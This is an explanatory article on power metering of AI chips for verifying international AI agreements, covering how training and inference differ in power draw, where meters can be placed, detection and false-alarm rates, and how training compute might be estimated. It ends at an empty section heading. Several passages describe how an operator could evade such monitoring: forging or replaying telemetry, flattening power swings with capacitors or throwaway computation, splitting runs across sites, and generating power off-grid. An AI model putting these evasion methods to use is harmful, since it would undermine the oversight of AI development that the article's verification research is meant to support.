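# Power metering of AI chips: telling training from inference and estimating compute from electricity use

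## Why meter the power of AI chips, and what would the meter have to show?

Power metering of AI chips is a proposed way to check what a data centre's computers are doing by measuring the electricity they draw. An inspector would attach a sensor to the power supply of chips already in service, record the current or power over time, and infer whether the chips are training a new AI model, running an existing one, or doing work unrelated to AI. The idea comes from research on verification, which studies how parties to an agreement could check that the others are keeping it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists energy monitoring among ten such methods. Nearly all the direct experiments date from 2026, and they used single chips or simulated data centres.

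Every version of the proposal involves an operator and a verifier. The operator is the company or state that runs the chips and may want to hide something. The verifier is the treaty inspectorate, rival government or domestic regulator that checks on the operator. The chips are accelerators, processors that carry out the arithmetic of AI models many operations at a time. The experiments almost always use graphics processing units (GPUs) from NVIDIA.

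### Training, inference and compute thresholds

A current AI model consists largely of adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them. Training is computation that changes the weights. In each training step, the chips run the model on a batch of examples (the forward pass), work out how much each weight contributed to the errors (the backward pass), and change the weights slightly (the optimizer update). A large run repeats this step many times on thousands of chips at once. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*).

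Inference means running the finished model, with its weights fixed, to produce outputs. A language model does this in two phases. In prefill, the chip reads the prompt, and in decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Unlike training, inference has no backward pass or optimizer update, so its power draw is different.

Most proposals for limiting AI development restrict large training runs and leave inference alone. The most capable models tend to be those trained with the most computation, so capping that computation holds back new capabilities while people keep using existing models. But most chips that can run a model can also train one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that favours an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, therefore concludes in its *Summary* of verification methods that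 if a state claims to use its chips only for inference, other states need a way to check.

A cap is usually a compute threshold, a limit on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The standard unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication. US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the best-known threshold. It required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations to the federal government, but did not forbid them. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked the order on 20 January 2025. NVIDIA's H100, a common data-centre GPU, performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format. At half that speed, 25,000 H100s would need about three months to reach 10^26 operations.

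MIRI's own draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is much stricter. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and any further training of an already trained model above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need a report in advance and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need neither. The ban would cover training runs like the one for DeepSeek-V3, an existing Chinese model, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

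The draft would also move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility under continuous monitoring. The 16-chip limit follows from the draft's compute thresholds. By the draft's arithmetic, 16 H100s working in an 8-bit format at half their peak speed would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so an operator with a small unmonitored cluster could not practically complete a banned run.

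The monitoring methods the draft lists include measurements of power, heat and network traffic, resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, mechanisms inside the chips, operators' declarations of their workloads, and reruns of those workloads. Where the available methods cannot give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, so better monitoring would allow more inference. Scher and colleagues do not expect power readings to be enough on their own. They think measurements at a data centre's perimeter give some clues, but reasonable assurance would probably require several methods together.

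They also concede that no political will for the agreement exists yet. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies made a milder request in a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signatories included senior executives, and they wanted the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The blogger thezvi reprinted the wording in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories asked for "technical and governance tools" but did not say which. Verification is an obvious candidate, because the statement describes every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and a party under that pressure has little reason to slow down unless it can see the others doing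 so.

The statement is about automated AI development, which somewhat weakens the premise that inference does not need to be controlled. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of advancing superintelligence much through inference alone. They wrote that if models could do that, an agreement would have to control inference as well, by more invasive means. A meter that separates training from inference would not help a verifier tell a customer-service chatbot from an AI system doing AI research.

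Compute thresholds also become outdated as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued for four years, matching a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, close to the level at which the draft requires no report. This is one reason the draft also restricts research on training methods, and why MIRI calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for capability.

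### Why measure from outside the chip?

GPUs already contain sensors, and software such as NVIDIA's NVML reads their power, temperature, clock speed and memory use, known together as on-chip telemetry. Rahman and Tajdari built a training detector from nine such readings taken once a second. But the readings reach the verifier through software that the operator controls. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, describe how a dishonest operator could invent readings, or replay those of a permitted job while a hidden one runs. Improving the detector doesn't help against this, because it never receives the true readings. Rahman and Tajdari accept that when the suspect owns the hardware, their results hold only if a hardware mechanism prevents the owner from altering the readings or injecting false ones.

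Drawing on an earlier estimate, Scher and colleagues expect on-chip mechanisms to need two to five years of development before they could withstand a capable state. They expect a further delay while manufacturers build new chips or retrofit old ones, since chips already in service can't be redesigned.

A separate sensor avoids both problems. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set out six layers of verification, one of which is analogue sensors, such as power meters, that inspectors could add to existing chips and secure physically. The other layers are security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) argue that on-chip logs, network taps and personnel-based methods all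 require some trust in the operator's hardware or staff, while an off-chip physical measurement does not. The verifier still has to trust the meter, so it must own the meter and deny the operator access to it.

The meter measures a side channel, a physical by-product of computation that unintentionally carries information about it. Power draw, heat, sound and electromagnetic emission are all examples. Side channels are best known from attacks, and Gargiulo and Kulp cite work in which attackers used them to recover the architecture and weights of neural networks, and even users' text. Defenders have also used them, for instance by measuring the magnetic field around a GPU to detect cryptojacking, the hidden mining of cryptocurrency on someone else's machine.

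The attacks show how much information the physical signal holds, which is encouraging for a verifier. They also give operators reason to worry that an inspector's probe will expose trade secrets, so Baker and colleagues want all parties to vet the sensors thoroughly and limit the sensors' capabilities.

Success in earlier side-channel work does not transfer directly to treaty verification, though. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, observe that existing models of chip power mostly predict power draw from a known workload, and that researchers fitted them largely under cooperative conditions. A verifier has to infer the workload from its power draw, working against an operator who chooses the program, the number format, the clock speed and what idle hardware does. Even a perfect meter covers only the chips it is attached to, so finding secret data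 centres is a separate task, as it is in Baker and colleagues' scheme.

### Three questions that need separate answers

Rahman and Tajdari treat whether a workload is training as the fundamental yes-or-no question for governance. The usual way to answer it is with a classifier, a program that learns from labelled recordings of training and other work, then sorts new recordings. Detecting training does not by itself establish a violation, because the MIRI draft allows training below 10^22 FLOP without any oversight. The draft also defines a training run broadly, including fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own outputs. Much of a reinforcement-learning run consists of generating those outputs, which is the same kind of work as inference.

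**Is this the declared work?** The operator declares what the chips are running, and the verifier looks for departures from that declaration. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that records the declared workloads and flags any later signal unlike the recordings. The method needs no examples of forbidden work. In principle, it is also harder to fool than a classifier, because hidden training has to resemble a declared job rather than just not look like training. But an alarm gives little indication of what went wrong, since an undeclared physics simulation could trigger it just as a training run would. A match also doesn't show that the declared work is allowed, so somebody still has to examine the declaration.

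**How much computation ran?** Enforcing a compute threshold requires an answer to this question, and the early literature was fairly hopeful about getting one. Wasil and colleagues thought that a reasonably accurate measurement of a site's energy use should convert into a reasonable estimate of its FLOP, though perhaps only well enough to catch large violations. However, Kimpson and colleagues point out that the energy used per operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the supply voltage. The operator controls all three, so a few energy-intensive operations can produce the same power reading as many efficient ones.

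Even an exact count of operations would not by itself show whether an operator had complied. The 25,000 H100s in the earlier example would also perform 10^26 operations in three months if they only answered customers' questions, which no training threshold forbids. An operator could also split one training run across several sites so that the count at each is low. The total becomes informative once the verifier knows what kind of work the chips did, or can subtract the work already accounted for.

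In a single facility, some of the three answers can be acceptable while another is not. If an operator declares one chatbot and secretly serves another, the declaration is false even though the chips are not training and the amount of computation may be ordinary. Now suppose the operator declares a fine-tuning run of 5 × 10^21 FLOP, which the MIRI draft would allow without approval, but continues it to 2 × 10^22. Only the amount of computation reveals this breach, because the chips are training, as declared, and the power pattern looks as it should.

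### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

The detectors in these studies work by assigning each recording a score and flagging the recording if the score exceeds a threshold. Write $s(x)$ for the score of recording $x$ and $\tau$ for the threshold. For a set $W$ of recordings, the flagged share is

$$d(W) = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{x \in W} \mathbb{1}[s(x) > \tau],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a flagged recording and 0 otherwise. When $W$ contains only training, $d(W)$ is the detection rate. When $W$ contains only permitted work, the same formula gives the false-alarm rate. Kimpson defines both in this way.

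Suppose a verifier has 1,000 recordings, 100 of training and 900 of permitted inference, and the detector flags 96 of the training recordings and 9 of the inference recordings. The detection rate is 96%, the false-alarm rate is 1%, and 96 of the 105 flags are correct. The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common training is. If only one recording in 1,000 contains training, as might be the case at a mostly honest facility, the verifier should expect the same detector to produce about one correct flag and ten false ones per 1,000 recordings.

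Accuracy, the share of all recordings that a detector labels correctly, hides this. In the second case, a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate. Continuous monitoring adds to the burden because a meter that makes back-to-back five-minute recordings produces 288 a day. At a 1% false-alarm rate, an operator who has done nothing wrong would be flagged about three times a day.

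Lowering the detection threshold catches more training but also raises more false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari use on-chip telemetry and report a detection rate of 98.90% with a false-alarm rate of 3.06% when the operator doesn't try to disguise the workload. They expect a regulator hunting for covert training to set the threshold low and accept more false alarms, and a cloud provider to set it high to avoid accusing paying customers. Other studies fix the false-alarm rate first. Kimpson and colleagues, using simulated data-centre power, detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

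Both results are for undisguised training. A detection rate holds for the kind of training in the test recordings, and a dishonest operator will pick another kind if it is harder to detect. A verifier therefore needs the detection rate against the best disguise the operator could practically use, which can be far below the rate for honest training.

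## Where can a meter be attached, and what can it see from there?

Electricity enters a data centre as high-voltage alternating current (AC) and reaches the chip as low-voltage direct current (DC). Transformers step the voltage down, distribution panels split the supply among racks (the cabinets that hold the servers), and power supplies convert AC to DC. In a conventional server, cables then carry 12-volt DC to each accelerator card, where regulators beside the chip lower it to about one volt. A verifier can measure power at the building or rack input, on a card's supply cable, or through the sensors built into the card.

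A meter at the building's input covers every chip inside, but it records only their combined power plus that of the cooling. It also misses fast changes. Each conversion stage contains capacitors, which store a little charge and release it when demand jumps, so the current upstream varies more gently than the current at the chip. ESAIL, a laboratory for energy-efficient computing, observed this smoothing on a single AMD card training an image model. The card's built-in sensor produced a jagged trace, while an external meter on the card's supply produced a fairly smooth one.

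### Sampling rate, aliasing and averaging

A meter turns a continuously varying signal into a list of readings. The sampling rate is the number of readings per second, in hertz (Hz). To capture a pattern that repeats $f$ times a second, a meter needs more than $2f$ readings a second. A pattern that repeats faster than half the sampling rate (the Nyquist frequency) shows up in the readings as a slower pattern that does not exist, an error called aliasing.

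Large training runs repeat their steps about once a second, and the power dips in each step while the chips exchange results. Suppose a run completes 0.9 steps a second and the meter takes one reading a second. Each reading then lands a tenth of a step earlier in the cycle than the one before, so ten readings trace one slow wave, and the record shows a 0.1 Hz cycle instead of the real 0.9 Hz one. An anti-alias filter, which removes fast patterns before the meter samples, would prevent the false wave but would also remove the real rhythm.

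Most meters also average, reporting the mean power over a window of length $\tau$. For a ripple $A\cos(2\pi f t)$, the mean over a window centred on $t$ is

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\int_{t-\tau/2}^{t+\tau/2} A\cos(2\pi f u)\,du = A\cos(2\pi f t)\cdot\frac{\sin(\pi f\tau)}{\pi f\tau}.$$

The ripple keeps its frequency, and its height shrinks by the factor

$$|H(f)| = \left|\frac{\sin(\pi f\tau)}{\pi f\tau}\right|.$$

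Averaging a meter's readings over 0.1 s preserves 98% of the height of a 1 Hz ripple, and averaging over 0.5 s preserves 64%. Averaging over 1 s removes the ripple entirely, because every reading covers exactly one full cycle. Sampling more often does not help, since the averaging happens first. For a 0.9 Hz ripple, averaging over 1 s preserves 11% of the height, or about 1% of the signal power, which scales with the square of the height. This is consistent with the roughly hundredfold loss that Kimpson and colleagues found in simulation.

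At $f = 0$ the factor is 1, so averaging does not affect a measurement of total energy. An electricity meter that reports every 15 minutes can give a good figure for a building's energy use without showing the training steps run there.

### Readings from the card's own sensors

The built-in sensors need no installation and measure more than power. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings from them: power draw, temperature, how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, two clock speeds, and the data traffic into and out of the card. An external power meter measures only power draw.

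They are slow, however. According to *PowerSensor3* (2025), NVIDIA GPUs produce a new power value only about ten times a second. The monitoring software can be even slower. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) gives a minimum interval of one second for one common NVIDIA tool and a tenth of a second for another. The standard power reading on recent cards is also a one-second average, and by the formula above, that averaging removes a 1 Hz rhythm. A detector that relies on this reading has to use power levels, slower changes and the other signals.

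*Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) reports the most thorough test of accuracy. Yang and colleagues ran a load that switched between high and low power on more than 70 GPUs, and compared the built-in readings with an external meter on the cards they had available. NVIDIA's documentation listed an accuracy of ±5 watts, but they found an error of roughly ±5%, which is 35 watts on a 700-watt H100. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites NVIDIA documentation that gives the same ±5%.

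This kind of error does little harm to comparisons between two workloads on the same card, because each card's readings rose almost exactly in proportion to its true power. Comparisons between cards are less reliable because the error differs from card to card. Over thousands of cards the errors may largely cancel, though Yang and colleagues warn that this is not guaranteed.

They also found that the sensor on the A100 and the H100 averages power over 25 milliseconds, then ignores the next 75, so it misses three quarters of what the card does. If a load repeatedly runs at full power for 50 milliseconds and idles for the next 50, and the sensor's window always lands in the busy half, the sensor reports twice the true average (ignoring idle power). In tests on an A100 with a load that repeated every 100 milliseconds, the energy error had a standard deviation of up to 30%. Inserting short delays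 between repetitions, so that the window landed on different parts of the cycle, reduced the error considerably.

Many chips also keep a running total of energy used, which can be a better source than the power reading. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) used NVIDIA's total because the one-second average power reading could not resolve short bursts of decode. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (McDaniel, Jantz and colleagues, 2026) also used the running total, on two AMD supercomputers where it refreshes every millisecond. Dividing the energy used between two readings by the time between them gives the average power, without the undocumented smoothing in the chip's own power figure.

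Those machines also have sensors on the circuit board, outside the chip, which refresh every 100 milliseconds. In product tests, they were accurate to within 5% on one machine and 1% on the other. They read slightly higher than the chip's sensors because they measure power before the last voltage conversion and so include its losses. The gap can be large, as on ESAIL's card, where the built-in sensor read about 20 watts low and the two energy totals differed by 11.7% for one model and 15.9% for another that used memory more heavily. A verifier who calibrates an energy estimate on built-in readings and then applies it to an external meter would carry that discrepancy into the result.

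### Forged readings and their remedies

All of this assumes that the readings are genuine, but an operator who controls the software can forge or replay them. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that even the H100 has no sealed log. The problem is smaller when the suspect is a customer renting GPUs from a cloud company. The customer does not control the operating system beneath the rented software, so the company can trust its own readings of what the customer does.

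Rahman and Tajdari describe what is needed to trust the readings when the operator under suspicion owns the hardware. The monitoring program must fetch the readings by a protected path, for instance from an isolated part of the GPU's firmware, and the chip must sign them with a key built into the hardware. Each batch must also include a fresh random number from the verifier, because otherwise the operator could replay last week's inference readings, which still carry valid signatures. The machine must check the monitoring software before running it, or the operator could install a version that labels everything as inference.

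Each of these safeguards depends on the others. If the operator can alter a reading before the chip signs it, the false reading will have a valid signature.

Today's security features are not strong enough for verification. Monfared and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly broken the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors. Researchers have also broken the H100's confidential-computing mode at low cost. NVIDIA declares advanced physical attacks out of scope for that mode. This is reasonable for a product meant to keep a customer's data private, but a verifier has to worry about an owner who can keep the chip in a laboratory for months.

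An external meter would make forgery harder even if it recorded only average power. The verifier could compare the meter's readings with the power the cards report, so an operator forging the cards' readings would have to match the meter to within a few per cent. Rahman and Tajdari made a similar comparison for 49 workloads on a desktop computer, using a household smart plug, although they did it to validate the sensor and not to catch a forger. The comparison would not authenticate the other eight readings. Because of this weakness, Rahman has since started a project, described on the research-funding site Manifund, that adds magnetic sensors, a thermal camera and microphones to a set of GPUs.

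### A current probe on the supply cable

The 2026 probe experiments all used a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop of wire that closes around a cable without cutting it. When the current in the cable changes, its magnetic field changes and induces a voltage in the coil, so a steady current induces no voltage, however large it is. The electronics add up the voltage over time to recover the current.

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a coil around the supply cable of an NVIDIA H200 NVL, and Kimpson used the same type of coil on the same model of card. The coil works from 34 Hz to 30 MHz, so it misses the steady part of the current and cannot measure how much energy the card used. It also has no voltage channel, so it records current, not power. Its recordings can show what kind of work a card is doing, but they cannot be used to estimate how much.

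Training steps repeat at around 1 Hz, also far below 34 Hz, so both studies recover this rhythm indirectly. They compute the strength of the fast fluctuations in successive 2-millisecond frames, and this strength rises and falls as the card moves through a training step.

The sampling is far faster than that of the built-in sensors, and probably faster than it needs to be. Gargiulo and Kulp took about 10 million readings a second, but nearly all the signal from AI work lay below 20,000 Hz. When they thinned the recordings to about 38,000 readings a second, their classifier's accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.6%. Kimpson took about 200,000 readings a second with a digitiser that had no anti-alias filter, so current fluctuations above 100,000 Hz appeared in the recording as false lower frequencies. During training, these added at most 0.32% to the signal's variance. On an idle card, where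 there is little real signal, they could be up to 13 times as large as everything else. Kimpson's alarm threshold depends partly on recordings of idle cards, so different equipment might change it.

The probe also misses the current that a card draws through a PCIe slot, the standard expansion slot on a computer's main board. The slot can supply up to 75 watts, which is an eighth of the total for a card using 600 watts. ESAIL and Yang and colleagues both measured this power with an adapter between the slot and the card. Installing the adapter means opening the server and removing the card. The adapter Yang and colleagues used still missed one low-voltage line that can carry 10 watts.

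Hall-effect sensors and shunts, unlike the coil, can measure steady current. A Hall-effect sensor responds to the magnetic field itself rather than to changes in it. It can clamp around a cable as the coil does, but is usually less accurate. A shunt is a small resistor placed in the circuit, and the voltage across it gives the current. It is simple and accurate, but someone has to cut into the supply line to install it. To estimate energy from a DC cable, a verifier needs one of these sensors and a voltage measurement.

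### Does a probe fit the racks now in use?

The H200 NVL is a PCIe card with its own supply cable. But in the common eight-GPU servers, the GPUs are modules that draw power from a shared board, and the nearest cables are the server's power cords.

In newer systems, the whole rack works as one machine. NVIDIA's GB200 rack holds 72 GPUs in 18 trays. Power shelves in the rack convert AC to DC and feed a busbar, a thick copper bar down the back. The trays draw from it at 54 volts, according to NVIDIA's account of its power design. TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like* describes blind-mate connections, which connect each component to the bar as it slides into place. It puts the rack's draw at 120 kilowatts, which is about 2,200 amperes at 54 volts. Neither the GPUs nor the trays have individual power cables where a probe could be attached.

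The obvious place left for a clamp is the AC supply to the power shelves. Flex's *Power shelf for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a datasheet for a newer rack's shelf, lists an output of 110 kilowatts and an AC input of 346 to 480 volts. The shelves can share the load, so a probe on one input would measure a portion of the whole rack's draw, not the draw of particular trays. A Rogowski coil with a voltage channel could measure energy here after all, because mains current alternates at 50 or 60 Hz, which is within the coil's range. But the kilohertz detail that the card-level classifiers use would have to pass back through the power supplies, and the 2026 probe studies did not test whether it does.

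A verifier could try to put a sensor between the busbar and a tray. NVIDIA has contributed its GB200 rack and tray designs to the Open Compute Project, which shares hardware designs across the industry, so an outside engineer could work from those. Installing the sensor would still mean modifying the rack, so operators would be less willing to accept it than a clamp.

The AC supply may not stay an option either. NVIDIA's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* promotes distributing power at 800 volts DC to avoid repeated conversions. In such a data centre, the cables into the rack would carry DC, so a verifier would again need Hall sensors or shunts to measure energy.

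### Meters at the rack, the building and the grid

Kimpson and colleagues expect meters at the rack or building input to take about ten readings a second, which is ample for detecting a 1 Hz rhythm, since two a second were enough in their simulations. The size of the power swings at that level depends on whether the chips' power draw rises and falls together. If 72 GPUs that each swing by 250 watts train one model in lockstep, their combined swing is 18 kilowatts. If they work independently, their swings mostly cancel, and the typical combined swing grows only with the square root of the number of chips, to about 2 kilowatts. NVIDIA describes the same effect in synchronised training, where the power draw of a whole cluster mirrors and amplifies that of a single machine.

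Grid operators dislike these swings, and manufacturers have begun to remove them. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* explains that capacitors in the rack's power shelves charge when the GPUs draw little and discharge when they draw a lot. Utility Dive reports that the same hardware will be available for GB200 racks. Futurum Group's *Is NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 Power Shelf the Answer to AI's Grid Strain?* gives the capacity as 65 joules per GPU. If a GPU's draw falls by 300 watts for the last third of every second, the capacitors would have to supply 100 watts for the other two thirds to keep the input flat, which is 67 joules. The capacitors can therefore store about enough energy to hide such a swing from any meter upstream, if all of their capacity is usable, even if the operator did not install them for concealment.

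Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a second meter between the energy store and the chips, though they did not simulate a store large enough to flatten the load. A meter on the store would also work, because the store has to charge and discharge in time with the training steps. Both meters are easy to attach if the store is a separate unit in the building. In the GB300, the store is inside the power shelf, so the unsmoothed current appears only on the busbar, where it is DC. Its 1 Hz rhythm is too slow for a Rogowski coil to pick up directly.

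Meters further upstream measure energy accurately. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) gives accuracies of 0.1% to 0.5% for the meters that grid companies use to bill one another. If there are meters at several levels, the downstream readings plus losses should equal the upstream reading, and any remainder points to an unmetered load. Parshall suggests combining grid-side accounting with power monitoring inside declared facilities to check that no electricity goes to hidden chips on the same site.

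At a large site, a small cluster can draw less power than the meter's margin of error. For a 30-megawatt site, an error of 0.2% is 60 kilowatts, while Parshall puts the draw of 16 H100s, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, at about 26 kilowatts with cooling. However, meters often measure changes much more accurately than absolute levels. On the Caltech campus, two meters on either side of a transformer, each with a rated accuracy of 0.5%, agreed to within about 0.02% of the load. A hidden cluster that switched on after metering began might therefore be detectable even if one that had always been running was not.

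An energy balance has to include every source of electricity at the site. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that an operator can generate electricity off the grid, where no utility meter will record it, so the verifier has to meter any on-site generators as well as the grid connection.

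## Why do training and inference draw power differently?

The part of a chip's power draw that varies with its work is roughly proportional to $aV^2f$, where $a$ is the share of circuits that switch in each clock cycle, $V$ the supply voltage, and $f$ the clock frequency. An accelerator draws the most power when data reaches its arithmetic units as fast as they can process it. When they have to wait for memory, the draw usually falls, though moving the data also takes power.

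A chip's arithmetic units wait for data when the chip performs too few operations for each byte it fetches. For the H200, *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) puts the threshold at about 206 operations per byte. Work above that threshold is compute-bound, meaning the arithmetic units limit its speed, and work below it is memory-bound.

Most of a language model's work is multiplying inputs by tables of weights. For each 16-bit weight, the chip fetches two bytes from memory and performs two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. Processing $B$ tokens together therefore gives $2B/2 = B$ operations per byte, ignoring other memory traffic. An H200 is firmly compute-bound when it processes 8,000 tokens at once, but spends nearly all its time fetching weights when it processes one.

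### One training step on one chip

The forward and backward passes both process thousands of tokens at once, so both are compute-bound. The backward pass is about twice as long because, as *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) explains, a typical layer needs one matrix multiplication going forward and two going back. One of the two works out how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which the layer before it needs, and the other how the error depends on the layer's own weights. For a model with $N$ weights, of which $N_t$ are being trained, and a batch of $D$ tokens, *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) gives the usual estimate:

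$$\underbrace{2ND}_{\text{forward}} + \underbrace{2ND + 2N_tD}_{\text{backward}}.$$

When every weight is trained, this comes to $6ND$ operations. In the power recordings of *LLM-PowerTrace*, the forward pass appears as a short stretch of high power, and the backward pass as a longer, more uneven one.

Power drops during the optimizer update because the chip's arithmetic units are mostly idle while it moves data. The common Adam family of optimizers stores two running averages for each weight. The chip has to read and write the weight, its gradient (the correction that the backward pass computed) and both averages. In a 16-bit format this moves sixteen bytes per weight, according to *FORGE* (2026), for only a dozen or so arithmetic operations, or about one per byte.

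The drop in power during the weight update is short. For a model with 8 billion weights, the update moves 128 gigabytes, which takes an H200 about 27 milliseconds at its full memory speed of 4.8 terabytes a second. The forward and backward passes over 8,192 tokens take about 0.8 seconds at half the chip's peak speed, so the drop lasts for around 3% of the step. Less efficient software would lengthen it. *FORGE* measured one plain version of the update at 24% of peak memory speed, and at that speed the drop would last about a tenth of a second.

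Gargiulo and Kulp recorded such dips with their current probe on an H200 and describe the update as the phase that most distinguishes training from inference. A dip doesn't follow every backward pass, because operators often run several forward and backward passes and add up the gradients before making one update. Power drops for longer when the run saves a copy of the model to disk, because computation largely pauses during the save.

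Slower instruments barely detect the rhythm in a single chip's power draw. Kimpson and colleagues read the built-in sensor of one busy A100 and found that the training rhythm changed its draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts, or 0.4% of board power. The sensor's slow readings may have blurred the dip, but the change was small mainly because a lone chip has no other chips to wait for.

### Prefill and decode

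Prefill resembles the forward pass of training. The chip processes all the tokens of a prompt together, which makes the work compute-bound. In decode, it must finish each token before starting the next, so for a single user it reads all the weights to process one token.

Prefill can draw much more power than decode. *RPU* (2026) measured an H100 at 90% of its rated power in prefill and 34% in decode, with few users at a time. On the A100 and H100, *The xPU-athalon* (2026) found decode at 50–60% of rated power and idle chips at about 20%. *AIMeter* (2025) recorded prefill peaks nearly 90 watts above decode on an A800, a variant of the A100. A chip slows its clock when it reaches its power limit, and *AIMeter* also observed that the clock ran slower and less steadily in prefill. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* found a slower clock in prefill on the H200 too. Under its 600-watt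 limit, the chip ran large matrix multiplications at 1.5–1.6 GHz in prefill and at about 1.83 GHz in decode.

Not all chips show this gap. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) found that prefill and decode drew about the same average power on a laptop GPU and on a small embedded GPU, and attributed this to the power that memory traffic consumes. *The xPU-athalon* also found no gap on Cerebras's very large chips.

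Even on data-centre GPUs, the power level alone does not identify inference. A chip serving many users processes one token for each of them in the same step, so it uses each weight it fetches in more calculations. *The 1/W Law* (2026) cites measurements in which an H100 drew 300 watts while processing one sequence and 600 watts while processing 128 at once. 600 watts is 86% of the chip's rated power, close to what training draws. A verifier who looked only at average power could easily mistake a busy chatbot server for a training run.

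The timing is a better clue. Modern serving software uses continuous batching, which adds new requests and removes finished ones at every decode step instead of waiting for a whole group to finish. The steps repeat, but the work in each one varies with the number of requests and the length of their texts. Prompts also arrive at irregular times, and each brings a short burst of prefill. Kimpson and colleagues therefore model inference power as noise spread over a broad band of frequencies, with random pulses on top. The model is based on how serving software schedules its work, but they chose the size of the fluctuations themselves and did not check it against measured traces.

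Some inference is regular. An operator running a large evaluation overnight may send equal batches through the model one after another, and Kimpson and colleagues accept that this could produce a cycle like training's.

### Why large runs swing about once a second

In the simplest arrangement for training on many chips, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. The copies must then average their gradients so that they all make the same update, and none can start the next step until the average is ready. During inference, the copies have nothing to average because each receives prompts and returns answers independently. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) reports a small test on two machines in which training sent about a gigabyte a second between them, roughly 100,000 times as much as inference.

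During the exchange, the arithmetic units on thousands of chips do little work. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by staff of Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, describes production runs in which chips draw close to their rated power while computing and close to idle power while communicating. Engineers try to overlap computation and communication, but most runs still have a substantial pause in computation at the end of each step.

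The cadence, the rate at which the steps repeat, follows from the size of the job. With $n$ chips, each performing $R$ operations a second, the computation in one step takes

$$T = \frac{6ND}{nR}.$$

Suppose a model with 100 billion weights is trained in batches of 8 million tokens on 10,000 H100s running at half their peak speed. The computation for each step takes 0.97 seconds. On 2,000 chips it would take about five seconds. Step time also varies during a run, because every step has to wait for the slowest chip. Kimpson and colleagues cite cases in which overheating or congested network links cut training speed by tens of per cent for periods of tens of seconds to hours.

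Their simulations of data-centre power are based on a model from Ko and Zhu (2025), *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. Ko and Zhu took the model's values from published measurements. Steps repeat at 0.5 to 1.5 Hz, the compute phase takes up 55–80% of each step, and power falls by about 30% on average during synchronisation.

Reported swings are often larger and slower than this. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that large clusters of modern accelerators may shed 80–95% of their load in a fraction of a second, every few seconds. Choukse and colleagues saw intervals between swings ranging from under a second to tens of seconds, with most of the fluctuation in one large run between 0.2 and 3 Hz. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) cites a yearlong grid record from the American utility Dominion with a cycle of about 0.40 Hz, or one every 2.5 seconds,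 which engineers first mistook for a grid stability fault. The model's 30% swing is therefore probably conservative for the largest runs, but its range of frequencies is too narrow. A detector tuned to one cycle a second could miss a run that takes ten seconds per step.

Inference servers do not wait for one another, so their power draw does not rise and fall together. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* reports an earlier comparison of training and inference in cloud data centres. Training peaked within about 3% of the rated power because the chips peaked together, while inference left about 21% of the rated power unused.

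Data centres without capacitors in their power shelves can smooth these swings in software instead. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes software that runs throwaway calculations on each GPU whenever the training job's activity drops. Microsoft's version slowed training by less than 5%, according to Choukse and colleagues, although the extra calculations waste energy. Because software can hide the swings, a flat power trace is weak evidence that no training is taking place.

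### Training with a weaker rhythm

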